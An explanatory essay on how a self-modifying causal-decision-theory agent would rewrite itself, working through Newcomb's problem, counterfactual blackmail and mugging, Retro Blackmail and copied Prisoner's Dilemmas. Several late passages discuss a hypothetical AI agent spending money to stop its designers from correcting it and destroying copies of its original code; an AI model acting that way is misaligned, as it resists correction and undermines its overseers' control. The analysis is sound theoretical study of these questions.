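The agent therefore predicts what its rewritten self would do and judges the results by what it wants now. In the paper's example, an agent meant to win at chess discovers a bug that would let it change its utility function to one that gives every outcome the maximum score. A realistic agent would not use the bug, because doing so would make its later self stop trying to win. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also be optimal by the original utility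 function in the situations it actually reaches.

This seems to conflict with the case for rewriting, in which a CDT agent installs a policy that will make a choice on Saturday that CDT considers wrong. But the proof assumes that the agent's observations do not depend on how it has modified itself. Everitt and colleagues consider this reasonable if the agent's internals have some protection from the outside world. A predictor that reads the agent's policy violates the assumption, because what the agent finds in the opaque box on Saturday then depends on the policy it installed on Sunday. The proof therefore does not rule out that such an agent would rewrite itself to one-box while its wants stay the same.

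## What the rewritten agent would do

A CDT agent that expects to face Newcomb's problem prefers a one-boxing program to its own, but Yudkowsky left open whether it would prefer some third program to both. If the agent could install any program, it would choose one that decision theorists call Son of CDT. This program takes one box if the predictor read the agent after the rewrite, and both boxes if it read the agent before.

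### Choosing a whole policy

A policy is a rule that assigns an act to each observation the agent might make. "Always take one box" is a policy, and so is "take one box on weekdays and both at weekends". Two programs with the same policy act the same way in every situation, so the agent only needs to compare policies, as long as nobody rewards or punishes it for how it thinks.

Installing a policy at time t is an act like any other, so CDT values it with its usual formula. The agent therefore installs

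π* = argmax_π Σ Pₜ(S) × u(install π at t, and S)

Here π is a policy, and "argmax" selects the policy with the largest sum. S ranges over the states of the world that installing a policy at t cannot influence. Pₜ(S) is the agent's credence in S at time t, given everything it knows by then. u is the utility of everything that would follow if the agent installed π at t in state S, including what the agent later does and what other people do because they have examined the agent. Where S leaves something to chance, such as whether a predictor makes a mistake, u is an average over the possible outcomes.

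Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, reach the same answer in words. An agent that rewrites itself at t will from then on do whatever would have been best according to the causal calculation as it stood at t. An ordinary CDT agent recalculates every time it chooses, so it can end up acting against its own earlier plans. In *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, an article on the online encyclopedia Arbital, a CDT agent pays $100 before the predictor arrives to have an assistant threaten to shoot it if it takes the $1,000. Once the predictor has left, the agent would pay another $100 to make the assistant go away. It wants money as much as before, but it now counts effects from a later moment, whereas Son of CDT would keep counting them from t.

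Usually, choosing a policy in advance leads to the same acts as updating on each observation and then picking the best act. Someone who decides at breakfast to take an umbrella if it rains does no better than someone who decides when they see the rain. In such cases the sum in the formula splits into one part for each observation, and the agent can maximise each part after making that observation.

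When a predictor reads the agent's policy, what the agent would do on seeing a million dollars, for example, can affect how likely it is to see them. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an agent that compares whole policies can act as though it had updated on its observations whenever that is the best policy. An agent that updates before choosing cannot always follow the best policy.

### What the new policy leaves fixed

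In the formula, a reading taken after t depends causally on the policy the agent has installed, so its consequences are part of u and vary with the policy. A reading taken before t is part of S, and the agent gives each possible result the same probability whichever policy it is considering.

The agent chooses its policy using Pₜ, its credences at t. If it has already ruled out a possibility by then, Pₜ gives that possibility no weight, so doing well if it happened doesn't count in a policy's favor. What the agent learns after t tells it which line of the policy to follow, but doesn't change the credences it used to choose the policy.

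These boundaries can differ. The agent may be ignorant of something it cannot influence, such as the result of a scan that a predictor took yesterday. It may also know in advance about something that a later reader of its policy will take into account.

### A rewrite at 7 a.m.

The table shows the formula's results for six problems if the agent rewrites itself at 7 a.m. The predictor is 99% accurate in the problems with boxes and always right in the others, as in their original versions. In the second row, q is the agent's credence at 7 a.m. that the opaque box will be full when the agent chooses.

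| Problem | Best policy at 7 a.m. | Expected payoff | Payoff of the main alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, reading at 8 | Take one box | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Newcomb's problem, reading at 6 | Take both boxes | qM + K | qM |
| Transparent boxes, reading at 8 | Leave the thousand if the large box is full, and take it otherwise | $990,010 | $11,000 |
| Counterfactual blackmail, code taken at 8 | Refuse to pay | $0 | −$100 million |
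| Counterfactual mugging, reading at 8, coin's result unknown at 7 | Pay if asked | $4,950 | $0 |
| Counterfactual mugging, reading at 8, agent knows at 7 that the coin landed tails | Refuse to pay | $0 | −$100 |

#### Newcomb's problem

Arbital explains the first two rows with a predictor that makes its forecast at 9, based on a scan of the agent from either 8 or 6. The predictor knows about the rewrite in either case, because a good enough scan at 6 would show that the agent was going to rewrite itself at 7, and how. But the rewrite affects only the scan at 8, so if the predictor used the scan from 6, one-boxing would cost the agent K and gain it nothing.

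The agent might reach the boxes without knowing when the predictor read it. Let r be its credence at 7 that, in such a case, the reading would come after the rewrite. A policy of taking one box gains an expected r × $980,000 through its effect on the prediction and costs $1,000, so it is worth adopting if r is above about 0.00102. Son of CDT therefore takes both boxes only if the agent was almost certain at 7 that the reading in such a case would come before the rewrite.

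Copying an agent has the same effect as reading it. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that will play a game against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both refuse. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 3. An agent that can rewrite itself before it is copied will adopt a policy of cooperating, because the copy will then have the same policy and the agent will get 2 rather than 1.

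If the agent first gets the chance to rewrite itself after it has been copied, CDT advises against rewriting itself to cooperate with that copy. The copy has the same opportunity and will reach the same conclusion, but neither agent's rewrite affects the other's. So if someone copied the agent at 6, and the agent and its copy both rewrote themselves in the same way at 7, they would still refuse to cooperate with each other. The agent and a copy made at 8, after the rewrite, would cooperate.

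#### Transparent boxes

With transparent boxes, the predictor fills the large box for agents that would leave the thousand if they saw the million. Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem* explains why the rule has to mention what the agent would see. The predictor couldn't always follow a rule of filling the box for exactly those agents that end up taking one box. An agent might take both boxes when the large one is full and only the large one when it is empty, so the predictor would break that rule whether or not it filled the box.

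There are four policies to compare, since the agent can take one box or both in each of two situations.

- Take only the large box in either situation: $990,000
- Take only the large box if it is full, and both if it is empty: $990,010
- Take both boxes in either situation: $11,000
- Take both boxes if the large one is full, and only the large one if it is empty: $10,010

The second policy does better, so Son of CDT leaves the thousand when it sees the million. It takes the thousand if the large box is empty, because what it would do in that case doesn't affect whether the predictor fills the box.

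A policy can also make the choice depend on outside events. Arbital credits Yudkowsky and Jack LaSota with the idea of a policy under which an agent that sees the million takes one box only if the stock market rises by the end of the day. If the predictor can foresee the market's movement, a full box in the morning is a sign that the market will rise, and the agent can buy shares before choosing. Suppose a rise is as likely as a fall. By the formula, this policy lowers the expected payoff from the boxes by about $490,000, so the agent would adopt it only if a very reliable market forecast were worth more than that.

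#### Counterfactual blackmail

In Soares and Fallenstein's counterfactual blackmail case, an artificial agent has made a fortune in the stock market. An honest researcher obtains its source code and can predict its behavior perfectly. The researcher has written a computer virus that would cost both of them at least $150 million. Once released, the virus stays inactive for a day, and the agent can stop it only by wiring the researcher $100 million. The researcher is very cautious and will release the virus only if the agent is going to pay.

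An ordinary CDT agent that learns of the virus after its release will pay, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher can see this in the code, and so releases the virus. If the researcher obtains the code at 8, an agent that rewrites itself at 7 can install a policy of refusing to pay. The researcher will then see that the threat would fail and will not release the virus.

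The policy commits the agent to losing $150 million if the researcher releases the virus anyway. This never happens if the researcher is a perfect predictor. If the researcher were right a fraction p of the time and acted on every forecast, refusing would cost (1 − p) × $150 million on average and paying would cost p × $100 million. Refusing would be better for any p above 0.6. At p = 0.99, refusing would cost $1.5 million on average and paying would cost $99 million.

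#### Counterfactual mugging

Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, describes an honest and perfect predictor that tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 after tails. The agent first learns of this arrangement when the predictor asks for the money, after the coin has landed tails.

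At that point paying has no good effects, so CDT recommends refusing. Before the toss, a policy of paying would have been worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, compared with nothing for a policy of refusing. In Nesov's story, the agent learns about the game too late to commit to paying. If an agent had installed a general policy at 7 and the predictor had read it at 8, that policy would already cover the case.

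The answer changes if the agent already knows at 7 that the coin landed tails. Its policy still affects the reading at 8, but the agent is sure it will not get the $10,000, so a policy of paying is worth −$100. If it instead knew the coin had landed heads, it would install a willingness to pay after tails, which would earn it $10,000 and never cost it anything.

Whether the agent installs a policy of paying depends on whether it knows the result of the coin toss. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, an online post, treats the probability of one half in the calculation as the agent's own uncertainty. Suppose the predictor tossed the coin at 6:30 and covered it with a cup. Installing a policy at 7 cannot influence which side is up, but it couldn't influence a fair toss at 7:30 either. In both cases, the agent's credence in heads is one half, and the predictor will pay or withhold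 the $10,000 based on what it reads at 8. The agent therefore installs a policy of paying in both cases.

Ignorance of the past does not help the agent in the same way in Newcomb's problem with a reading at 6. The agent doesn't know what the scan showed, but it would have to influence the scan to gain the million. In the mugging, it only needs to influence the predictor's later forecast. Depending on the coin, that forecast either earns the agent $10,000 or leads it to hand over $100.

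Under the formula, the agent's choice also depends on which other predictors it thinks it might meet. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined one that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay in the mugging. If the agent expected to meet exactly one of the two predictors, it would rewrite itself to refuse once it thought the chance of meeting the commenter's predictor was more than about 33%.

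### How close this is to other decision theories

Arbital describes Son of CDT as following logical decision theory for correlations that form after 7, and CDT for those that formed earlier. Under logical decision theories, such as Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory, an agent decides as though it were choosing the output of its decision algorithm, including wherever a predictor has worked out that output in advance.

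The formulas for functional decision theory and Son of CDT both rank policies by expected utility and apply the best one to whatever the agent observes. A functional agent supposes that its algorithm outputs π and works out what that implies for every forecast that depends on the algorithm, however old the forecast is, while Son of CDT supposes only that someone installed π at 7. According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, the program acts as if it controls things that are logically correlated with its choices, provided they are also causally downstream of its creation.

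Arbital's description fits the first five rows of the table but needs a qualification for the sixth. There, the correlation between the agent's choice and the forecast forms at 8, after the rewrite, but the agent refuses to pay. An updateless theory ranks policies without first taking the agent's observations into account, so it can recommend paying even when the agent has known all along how the coin landed. Son of CDT instead ranks policies by what the agent believed at 7. The description is accurate only if the logical theory it mentions starts from those beliefs.

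### Reena and Gloria

Yudkowsky gives a different account of what a CDT agent would become. It rests on a distinction between two classes of problem.

- In an action-determined problem, the outcome depends on nothing about the agent except acts it has already performed.
- In a decision-determined problem, the outcome may also depend on what sort of choice the agent makes in a decision it faces at some point, even before it makes that choice. It depends on nothing else about the agent, such as its name, its genes or the reasoning behind its choice.

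Every action-determined problem is also decision-determined. Buying a cup of coffee is usually action-determined, because the shop responds to the payment, not to a forecast of it. Newcomb's problem is decision-determined but not action-determined, because the sort of choice the agent makes matters both when the predictor fills the box and when the agent chooses.

Nozick's rule about random choices would make the problem fail the definition, because the outcome would depend on how the agent chose. An agent that takes one box because of a coin toss would find it empty, while one that takes it after careful thought would probably find it full. Yudkowsky therefore drops the rule and assumes that the predictor is equally reliable about every kind of agent.

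He then imagines an agent called Gloria. For any decision-determined problem she fully understands, Gloria works out the expected payoff to agents who make each choice, and makes the choice with the highest. In Newcomb's problem she takes one box. She does not need to know about the problem in advance, because the predictor will have foreseen how she would reason when she came to it. No agent can systematically do better than Gloria on decision-determined problems, and on action-determined problems she does what CDT recommends.

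Reena is a causal agent who can make and keep resolutions. If she knows she will face a decision-determined problem, but not which one, she can resolve to do whatever Gloria would do in her place. If she might face one without warning, she can extend the resolution to every decision-determined problem she encounters. Yudkowsky concludes that Reena "transforms herself wholly into Gloria".

He relies on the fact that an early resolution changes the predictor's forecast as well as Reena's act. That is true for every predictor who hasn't read her yet. But her resolution covers every problem she will ever face, and some of those may involve a predictor who read her yesterday. A resolution made today can't change what that predictor found, so by her own causal standard, Reena should exclude such cases from her resolution.

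Yudkowsky thinks the timing is irrelevant, since in a decision-determined problem agents who take one box because of an early resolution receive the same as agents who settle on one box at the last minute. The payoffs are indeed the same, but CDT does not rank acts by how well the agents who perform them tend to do. If it did, it would recommend taking one box to an agent already standing in front of the boxes, and Reena would not need a resolution.

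On a strict calculation, then, Soares and Fallenstein are right that the agent keeps an exception for earlier readings. Yudkowsky's conclusion can still hold when the agent has fewer options. Let a be the chance that it will meet Newcomb's problem with a reading after 7, and b the chance that it will meet the problem with a reading before 7. Compared with leaving CDT unchanged, the two rewrites are worth:

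- Becoming Gloria: $979,000 × a − $1,000 × b
- Becoming Son of CDT: $979,000 × a

If an agent could only stay as it was or become Gloria, it would become Gloria unless earlier readings were more than 979 times as likely as later ones. If it could install any policy, it would choose Son of CDT, which is better than Gloria by $1,000 × b.

### Whether the agent would bother with the exception

In online discussions of the rewrite, some people have doubted that the agent has any motive to write an exception for earlier readings. They argue that at 7 the agent is choosing a program, not boxes, and that a perfect predictor who examined it at 6 already knows which program it will choose. If it installs plain one-boxing, the predictor will have foreseen this and put the million in the box.

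A CDT agent would reject the argument. Suppose the agent fully expects to install plain one-boxing, and so is 99% confident that a predictor who read it at 6 will have filled the box. Plain one-boxing would then be worth $990,000 against this predictor. Adding the exception would raise that to $991,000, because the agent would also collect the thousand, and nothing it did at 7 could alter the scan. This is the dominance argument for taking both boxes, applied two hours before the choice. The agent therefore adds the exception and, on reflection, expects to find the box empty, since the predictor will have foreseen the exception too.

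A second version of the objection also makes the mistake of judging an act by how well those who perform it do. On this version, an agent that wants money should rewrite itself to one-box against early readers, because agents that do so leave with more money. The comparison would be right if the rewrite led the predictor to read the agent again, but then the reading that mattered would come after 7, and the exception would not apply.

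The motive is real but can be very small. The exception is worth K multiplied by the chance of meeting an early reader, so an agent that put the chance at one in a thousand would pay up to $1 for it. If the chance were zero, the agent would have no reason to prefer either program, and Reena could become Gloria without losing anything.

A small risk of error could also outweigh the benefit. If the exception misfired against a predictor who had read the agent after 7, the agent would lose $979,000 on average. When early and late readings are equally likely, the exception is worth writing only if the chance of such a misfire is below about 0.1%. An agent that did not trust its programming might therefore leave the exception out, and would then behave like Gloria.

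### What later descendants inherit

Son of CDT may also be able to rewrite itself or build other agents. An ordinary CDT agent that wrote a new program at 9 would make it one-box only against predictors who read the program after 9. One might expect Son of CDT to do the same, moving the cutoff to the time when it writes the new program.

Son of CDT has no reason to rewrite itself again. It judges a successor by the calculation made at 7, in which a predictor who reads the agent at 8 responds to whatever the agent's policy will lead to, including the successors it will build. If it were going to build a successor at 9 that took both boxes against this predictor, it would lose an expected $979,000. Moving the boundary back to 5 would also be a mistake, because the successor would give up K against anyone who had read the agent at 6. The best successor therefore keeps the boundary at 7.

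Arbital concludes that the same is true of all the agent's descendants. Each one treats the moment when the original CDT agent first wrote the code as special, even if the original no longer exists. What the original knew at that moment also still affects their choices. If it did not know at 7 how the coin in the mugging had landed, a descendant built at 9 would pay the $100 even if the descendant knew from the start that the coin had landed tails.

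Decision theorists who study self-modification call properties that persist through it "tiling" properties. Demski's *Understanding Trust* sketches tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility, including agents that follow several versions of updateless decision theory. Son of CDT keeps following the calculation made at 7 through further self-modification, and it keeps its exception for earlier readings.

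Because the boundary never moves, the timing of the first rewrite matters. A CDT agent that put off its rewrite from 7 until 9 would permanently treat a predictor who read it at 8 as an early reader. If there is a 1% chance that a predictor will read it during those two hours and later offer it the boxes, the delay costs the agent $9,790 on average. Under CDT, an agent with a free choice should therefore rewrite itself as early as it can.

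## Predictions made from the agent's earlier code

However early a CDT agent rewrites itself, someone may already have a copy of its original program. That person could wait years before using the copy to predict what the agent will do, and could foresee the rewrite. The agent would still calculate that the rewrite comes too late to influence the prediction, because the copy was made first.

### When the information leaves the agent

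A predictor may read the agent's code a lifetime or a fraction of a second before the agent chooses. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) mentions a predictor that observes the agent's DNA at birth. Even if this predictor didn't make its forecast until the agent was fifty and about to see the boxes, CDT would recommend two-boxing at any time after the birth, because nothing the agent did later could change what the predictor had observed.

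At the other extreme, the philosopher Peter Slezak suggested in 2013 that a predictor could use brain signals that reveal a decision 350 to 400 milliseconds before the person is aware of it. *When to take one box, when to take two* dismisses this version because it leaves almost no time to think between the prediction and the choice. But an agent would still have plenty of time to rewrite itself before the predictor read the signals, even if it did so only a minute before choosing.

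A predictor can also combine information from different times. In *When to take one box, when to take two*, the predictor examines people in a special room and may also know their age, grades and birthplace. An agent that rewrote itself on the way to the room could change what the examination shows, but not its past grades.

The time of reading is easy to get wrong with machines, because code can be stored. Suppose an agent rewrites itself at 7, and at 9 a researcher opens a backup of its code made at 6. The time of reading is 6. Clock times are only a convenient way to keep track of causes. If the researcher also studied what the agent did at 8, and the rewrite had affected that, the forecast would depend partly on the rewrite.

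### A chance to rewrite before copying and another after it

Soares and Fallenstein's copied agent cooperates with its copy if it rewrites itself before the copying, and refuses if it first gets the chance afterwards. They show this with a single agent that gets both chances:

1. At t = 1, the agent can rewrite itself.
2. At t = 2, someone makes an exact copy of it.
3. At t = 3, the agent and the copy can each rewrite themselves.
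4. At t = 4, the two play their game of cooperating or refusing, which is known as a Prisoner's Dilemma.

The agent's payoffs are:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent refuses | 3 | 1 |

At t = 1, CDT recommends installing a program that cooperates, because the copy will then run the same program. The rewrite raises the agent's payoff from 1 to 2, so the agent would give up to 1 unit of payoff to make it.

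This assumes that neither player can tell which of them is the original. If they could tell, and the agent cared only about the original's payoff, it would prefer a program that makes the original refuse and the copy cooperate, which would give the original 3.

Now suppose the agent did not take the chance at t = 1. Let c be its credence at t = 3 that the copy will cooperate.

- Rewrite to cooperate: 2 × c + 0 × (1 − c) = 2c
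- Keep CDT and refuse: 3 × c + 1 × (1 − c) = 2c + 1

Keeping CDT is better by 1 for every value of c. At t = 1 the agent would have paid up to 1 to get the rewrite, but now it would pay up to 1 to avoid it. Its goals are the same, but its rewrite can no longer affect the copy. The copy does the same calculation, so each leaves with 1 instead of 2.

An agent that rewrites itself at t = 1 can do so again at t = 3. If its new program still used CDT to decide on further rewrites, both players would switch back to refusing and get 1 each.

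Soares and Fallenstein agree with CDT that if an outside programmer could alter the agent after the copying and leave the copy alone, the programmer should make the agent refuse. They object only when the agent makes the change itself, because the copy is running the same program in the same position and will do whatever the agent does. A causal theorist would answer that the agent's rewrite has no more influence on the copy than the programmer's would. The two sides agree on the facts but disagree about whether the agent, in working out what would happen if it chose differently, should hold the copy's choice fixed.

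The result at t = 1 does not require a perfect copy. If the copy makes the same choice as the agent with probability m, a program that cooperates has an expected payoff of 2m, and one that refuses has an expected payoff of m + 3(1 − m), or 3 − 2m. Rewriting is therefore worthwhile if m is above 75%. If m is 90%, rewriting raises the agent's expected payoff from 1.2 to 1.8.

### Retro Blackmail

An agent loses only 1 by failing to cooperate with its copy. Soares and Fallenstein describe a problem with higher stakes, called Retro Blackmail. It resembles their counterfactual blackmail case, in which a wealthy trading agent could protect itself by installing a policy of refusing blackmail before a researcher took its code. In Retro Blackmail, the researcher already has the agent's original code.

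The agent knows this and has an opportunity to rewrite itself. Before deciding whether to release the same virus, the researcher predicts how the agent will use that opportunity. As before, an active virus would cost each of them $150 million, and the agent can stop it only by paying $100 million. The researcher is cautious and releases the virus only when confident that the agent will pay.

The agent's results are:

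| | Researcher releases the virus | Researcher does not release it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent has rewritten itself to refuse | −$150 million | $0 |
| Agent has not rewritten itself | −$100 million | $0 |

If the rewrite can't influence the researcher's decision, it never helps the agent, and it costs $50 million if the virus is released. CDT therefore advises against it. The researcher can work this out from the original code, so he or she releases the virus and the agent pays $100 million. If the original code would have led the agent to accept the rewrite, the researcher would not have released the virus.

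Soares and Fallenstein argue that the agent would decline the protective rewrite even if nobody had stolen its original code yet. Whenever the researcher obtains that code, it will be a record of the agent as its programmers first wrote it, and no rewrite the agent makes can change that record.

The agent might even pay to stop someone from installing the protection. If it is certain that the researcher will release the virus, being unable to pay would cost it an extra $50 million. Soares and Fallenstein give $49 million as a price it would accept, since by its own calculation it would end up $1 million better off.

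The agent expects the protective rewrite to cost it s × $50 million, where s is its credence that the researcher will release the virus. Soares and Fallenstein note that s can consistently be 1, since an agent that is sure it will decline the rewrite can also be sure that the researcher has foreseen this. But an agent that is sure it will accept the rewrite can put s close to zero, which makes the expected cost very small.

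Suppose the researcher is right 99% of the time, and the rewrite would also deter other blackmailers, which is worth $1 million to the agent. The agent then does whatever it expects to do. If it expects to accept, it puts s at 0.01 and the expected cost of the danger from this researcher at $500,000, so it accepts. If it expects to decline, it puts s at 0.99 and the expected cost at $49.5 million, so it declines.

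This way out works only if the agent has to treat all blackmailers alike. If it can write an exception for people who read its earlier code, it will refuse to pay other blackmailers but will still pay this researcher. It then gets the $1 million without accepting any extra risk, and the researcher can still blackmail it.

An agent following functional decision theory doesn't need protection from blackmail. Yudkowsky and Soares describe one that refuses to pay in a similar case, even when it has the blackmail letter and knows that the blackmailer mispredicted it. It refuses because being that kind of agent makes blackmail less likely. If the original code that the researcher copied were this agent's, the researcher would have no reason to threaten it.

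### Why foreseeing the rewrite is not enough

In Newcomb's problem, a predictor that copied the agent's code at 6 may foresee that the agent will rewrite itself at 7 and still predict the rewritten agent's choice correctly 99% of the time.

In a causal diagram, arrows run from the original code to both the forecast and the rewrite. CDT treats the rewrite like any other act and removes the arrow leading into it, so the forecast stays the same whichever program the agent installs.

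Agents that install plain one-boxing at 7 nevertheless receive $990,000 on average, while agents that install an exception for earlier readings receive $11,000.

A causal theorist can reply by imagining programs assigned at random, as in the earlier experiment with boxes. If a technician broke into the agents at 7 and installed plain one-boxing in an unpredictable half of them and two-boxing in the rest, the one-boxers would end up about $1,000 poorer than the two-boxers. Agents that choose one-boxing for themselves do well because their original code led to both the rewrite and the favourable forecast.

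The predictor might also forecast the original program well but fail to anticipate any rewrite. A CDT agent that installed plain one-boxing would then find the box full only 1% of the time and receive $10,000 on average, compared with $11,000 for taking both. In this case, the causal calculation and the agents' actual results both favor taking both boxes.

A theorem in Sjölander's paper supports the causal theorist, within limits. If people's beliefs about the problem are correct, and their decision theory affects what they receive only through their acts, then no theory that prescribes the same act to everyone does better on average than CDT. The second condition fails if the predictor reads the agent's current code, because the agent's theory then also affects the forecast. If the predictor has only the code from 6, the condition holds for changes made at 7, because a theory adopted at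 7 can affect the agent's winnings only through what the agent does with the boxes.

Sjölander's model has a single, undated variable for the agent's decision theory. For an agent that rewrites itself, this variable needs to be split into the theory the agent had at 6 and the theory it has from 7 onwards. Only changing the earlier theory affects the forecast, and doing so can lower the probability of a two-boxing forecast by as much as 2p − 1, or 98 percentage points. The agent at 7 can change only the later theory, but whoever wrote the program could have changed the earlier one.

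### When the agent does not know which code the predictor used

If the agent won't know whether the predictor used its old code or its new code, even a slight chance of a new reading can justify one-boxing, as in the 7 a.m. example. How slight the chance can be depends on the predictor's accuracy. Let q be the probability that the predictor used the old code, and let w be the agent's credence that the box is full in that case. When the agent chooses its program at 7, the two policies for such situations are worth:

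- One box: q × wM + (1 − q) × pM
- Both boxes: q × wM + (1 − q) × (1 − p)M + K

The terms containing w are the same, so the agent doesn't need to know how an old-code predictor would have filled the box. Subtracting the second line from the first shows that one-boxing is better if

(1 − q)(2p − 1)M > K

The left side is the chance that the predictor read the new code, multiplied by what one-boxing gains against such a predictor before the agent gives up the thousand. This is Sjölander's condition again, with Δ equal to (1 − q)(2p − 1). The required chances of a new reading are:

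| Accuracy p | Chance of a new reading above which one-boxing pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 0.99 | 0.102% |
| 0.90 | 0.125% |
| 0.60 | 0.5% |
| 0.51 | 5% |

The same arithmetic applies to a predictor that combines school records with a fresh examination. If a one-boxing program would raise the probability of a one-boxing forecast by more than 0.1 percentage points through its effect on the examination, the agent should rewrite itself to one-box.

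In Newcomb's problem, the agent needs only a small chance that the predictor read its new code, because the $1,000,000 prize is a thousand times larger than the $1,000 prize. It needs a much higher chance in problems where the payoffs are closer in size.

In Retro Blackmail, assume that the researcher predicts perfectly and that the agent is sure a researcher with its old code would release the virus. If q is the chance that the researcher reads the old code, a policy of refusing to pay has an expected cost of q × $150 million, because a researcher who reads the new code will leave the agent alone. A policy of paying costs $100 million whichever code the researcher reads. Refusing is therefore better only if the chance that the researcher reads the new code is above one third.

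In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that rewrites itself into a cooperative program gains 1 if someone copied it after the rewrite and loses 1 if someone copied it before. The agent therefore expects to gain from the rewrite only if the chance of later copying is above one half.

The agent earns more when it doesn't know whether the predictor used its old code or its new code. It installs one-boxing for uncertain cases only because doing so affects predictors that use the new code. But a predictor with the old code will foresee the change and fill the box too, so the agent expects $990,000 against either kind. An agent that could tell them apart would take both boxes whenever the predictor had used the old code, and would average $11,000 in those cases.

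At 7, a CDT agent would still pay up to $500 for the ability to tell whether the predictor had read its old or new code, if the two were equally likely. It calculates that this ability would let it collect an extra $1,000 whenever the predictor had read the old code, and that nothing it does now can affect that predictor. Yet agents with the ability receive $500,500 on average, compared with $990,000 for agents without it.

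### Leaving the choice to the machine

Soares and Fallenstein use Retro Blackmail to answer the objection that people who build a self-modifying machine may not need to study decision theory. The reasoning behind the objection is that a capable machine would have reason to improve its own decision-making, so it could presumably find and correct any mistake in the theory it started with.

Soares and Fallenstein grant that a CDT machine would correct many of its flaws. For example, if it could rewrite itself before being copied, it would start cooperating with the copies it was about to meet. But it would judge each correction by its current method of working out what would happen if it acted differently. They call this method, together with the machine's preferences, its optimization target. A machine has an incentive to get better at hitting its current target, but no general incentive to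 replace it.

The agent's vulnerability to people who have its original code is not a mistake by the standards of its current decision method, so the agent won't correct it. The agent may also spend money to stop its designers from correcting it. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that the designers must themselves make sure the agent starts with a satisfactory target.

Someone who accepts CDT might say that this begs the question. If others already have the machine's code, declining the protective rewrite is the right choice, even if the machine is unlucky to face that choice. On this view, the machine has no defect for its designers to correct.

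That reply defends the machine's choice, but not the plan to leave the choice to the machine. Consider a designer who also follows CDT, will bear the machine's losses, and has not yet written the program. If the designer writes a program that refuses to pay, the researcher will read it and withhold the virus, and nobody will lose anything. If the designer writes a CDT program and lets it improve itself, the researcher will release the virus, and the designer will lose $100 million. Because writing the program causes what the researcher later reads, a designer who follows CDT will write the program that refuses.

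The argument against delegation therefore holds even if CDT is right about what the machine should do, because the designer acts earlier and can influence more than the machine can. Soares and Fallenstein likewise say that someone writing a program to play against its own copy should not give it CDT. The designer's advantage is also limited, because the designer cannot influence a prediction that someone made by studying the designer before the program existed.

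### Who would have the original code

How much the machine would lose by delegating depends on how often it meets someone who is using its original code to predict it. Soares and Fallenstein show that such a person could exploit the machine, but do not estimate how often this would happen.

The danger of being predicted from an earlier version seems remote for people, because nobody keeps a copy of a person's mind from childhood. Software is easier to copy. A thief could take a backup of an agent's earlier code, or a company might publish it. Arbital mentions agents running on Ethereum, a public blockchain where anyone can inspect the programs.

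A blackmailer may not need the full code. It might be enough to know that the machine began as a CDT agent, could rewrite itself freely and would pay once the virus was out. The researcher in Retro Blackmail would gain $100 million if the machine paid and lose $150 million if it refused. A researcher who cared only about the expected amount would release the virus if the chance of payment was above 60%, but the cautious researcher in the story would want to be more certain.

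The case is also less likely because the researcher must be willing to risk losing $150 million, and the machine must have no cheaper way to stop the virus, such as calling the police. The researcher must also ignore the machine's current code or be unable to get it. If there were a 1% chance that such a blackmailer would ever appear, a machine that would pay would have an expected loss of $1 million. This loss is a reason for designers to choose the machine's decision theory with care, but it is far from showing that a machine left to itself would usually fail.

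An agent's programmers are the people most likely to have its original code. In another of Soares and Fallenstein's examples, a machine plays a Prisoner's Dilemma with its own programmers, who can predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate. If they cooperate when they predict that it will, and the payoffs are the same as in the game with the copy, a machine that cooperates can expect 1.8 and one that refuses can expect 1.2.

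If the programmers rely on the code they originally wrote, a CDT machine will refuse to cooperate, however it rewrites itself. If they might look at its current code instead, it will install a cooperative program once it thinks the chance that they will is above 62.5%. Programmers could therefore make the machine cooperative by regularly inspecting it while it runs and letting it know that they do. This problem seems more likely to arise than blackmail with a market-crashing virus.

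### Whether a very early rewrite would help

Arbital reports an objection that computer scientists find especially serious: no sufficiently advanced AI would use CDT "for longer than 500 milliseconds". If an AI rewrote itself that quickly, almost everyone who scanned it while it was running would read the new program, as would anyone who copied it after the first half-second. Few predictions would then be based on the earlier code.

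Rewriting itself would not change what the machine's original code was, because that code existed before the machine took its first step. Even if it rewrote itself in its first millisecond, it would still make an exception for people who had the original code, and its later versions would keep that exception. Rewriting itself that early would therefore work no better against Retro Blackmail than doing so a year later.

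A CDT machine could protect itself in other ways, such as destroying the remaining copies of its original code before a researcher obtained one. Any later predictor would then have to read the new program, and CDT counts this effect because destroying the copies causes it. If the machine thought there was a 1% chance that destroying the copies would prevent a successful blackmail, it would pay up to $1 million to destroy them.

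The machine could also invite a researcher who already has its old code to read the new code before deciding about the virus. If the researcher agreed, a policy of refusing would deter the researcher in the usual way, so the machine would install it. But a blackmailer has an obvious reason to decline.

Online discussions of the problem have also suggested building an agent that acts as it would have committed itself to act before anyone had read its code, even if it did not exist at the time. Such an agent would refuse to pay a researcher who had its original code. A CDT machine wouldn't rewrite itself into this agent, for the same reason it declines the protective rewrite, so its designers would have to build it that way from the start.

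Backdating the commitment also fails if there is no suitable earlier moment. Suppose two civilizations that have never been in contact happen to write identical programs, which later meet in a Prisoner's Dilemma. No earlier commitment would have influenced both programs. If both cooperated, each would get 2 instead of 1, but a rule based on earlier causal influence gives neither a reason to cooperate.

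### A starting theory that nobody chose

The argument about delegation assumes that designers decide which theory a machine starts with. Language models learn from examples and feedback, so training could settle this without anyone intending it. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* reports an experiment in which the language model Kimi K2.6 was trained on Prisoner's Dilemmas against a copy of itself, using reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. Afterwards the model was more sympathetic to CDT, even in abstract discussion.

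A plausible explanation is that the two copies sometimes made different choices during training. A copy that refused while the other cooperated would have received the highest score, so training could have strengthened refusal, even though both copies would have scored higher if they had learned to cooperate.

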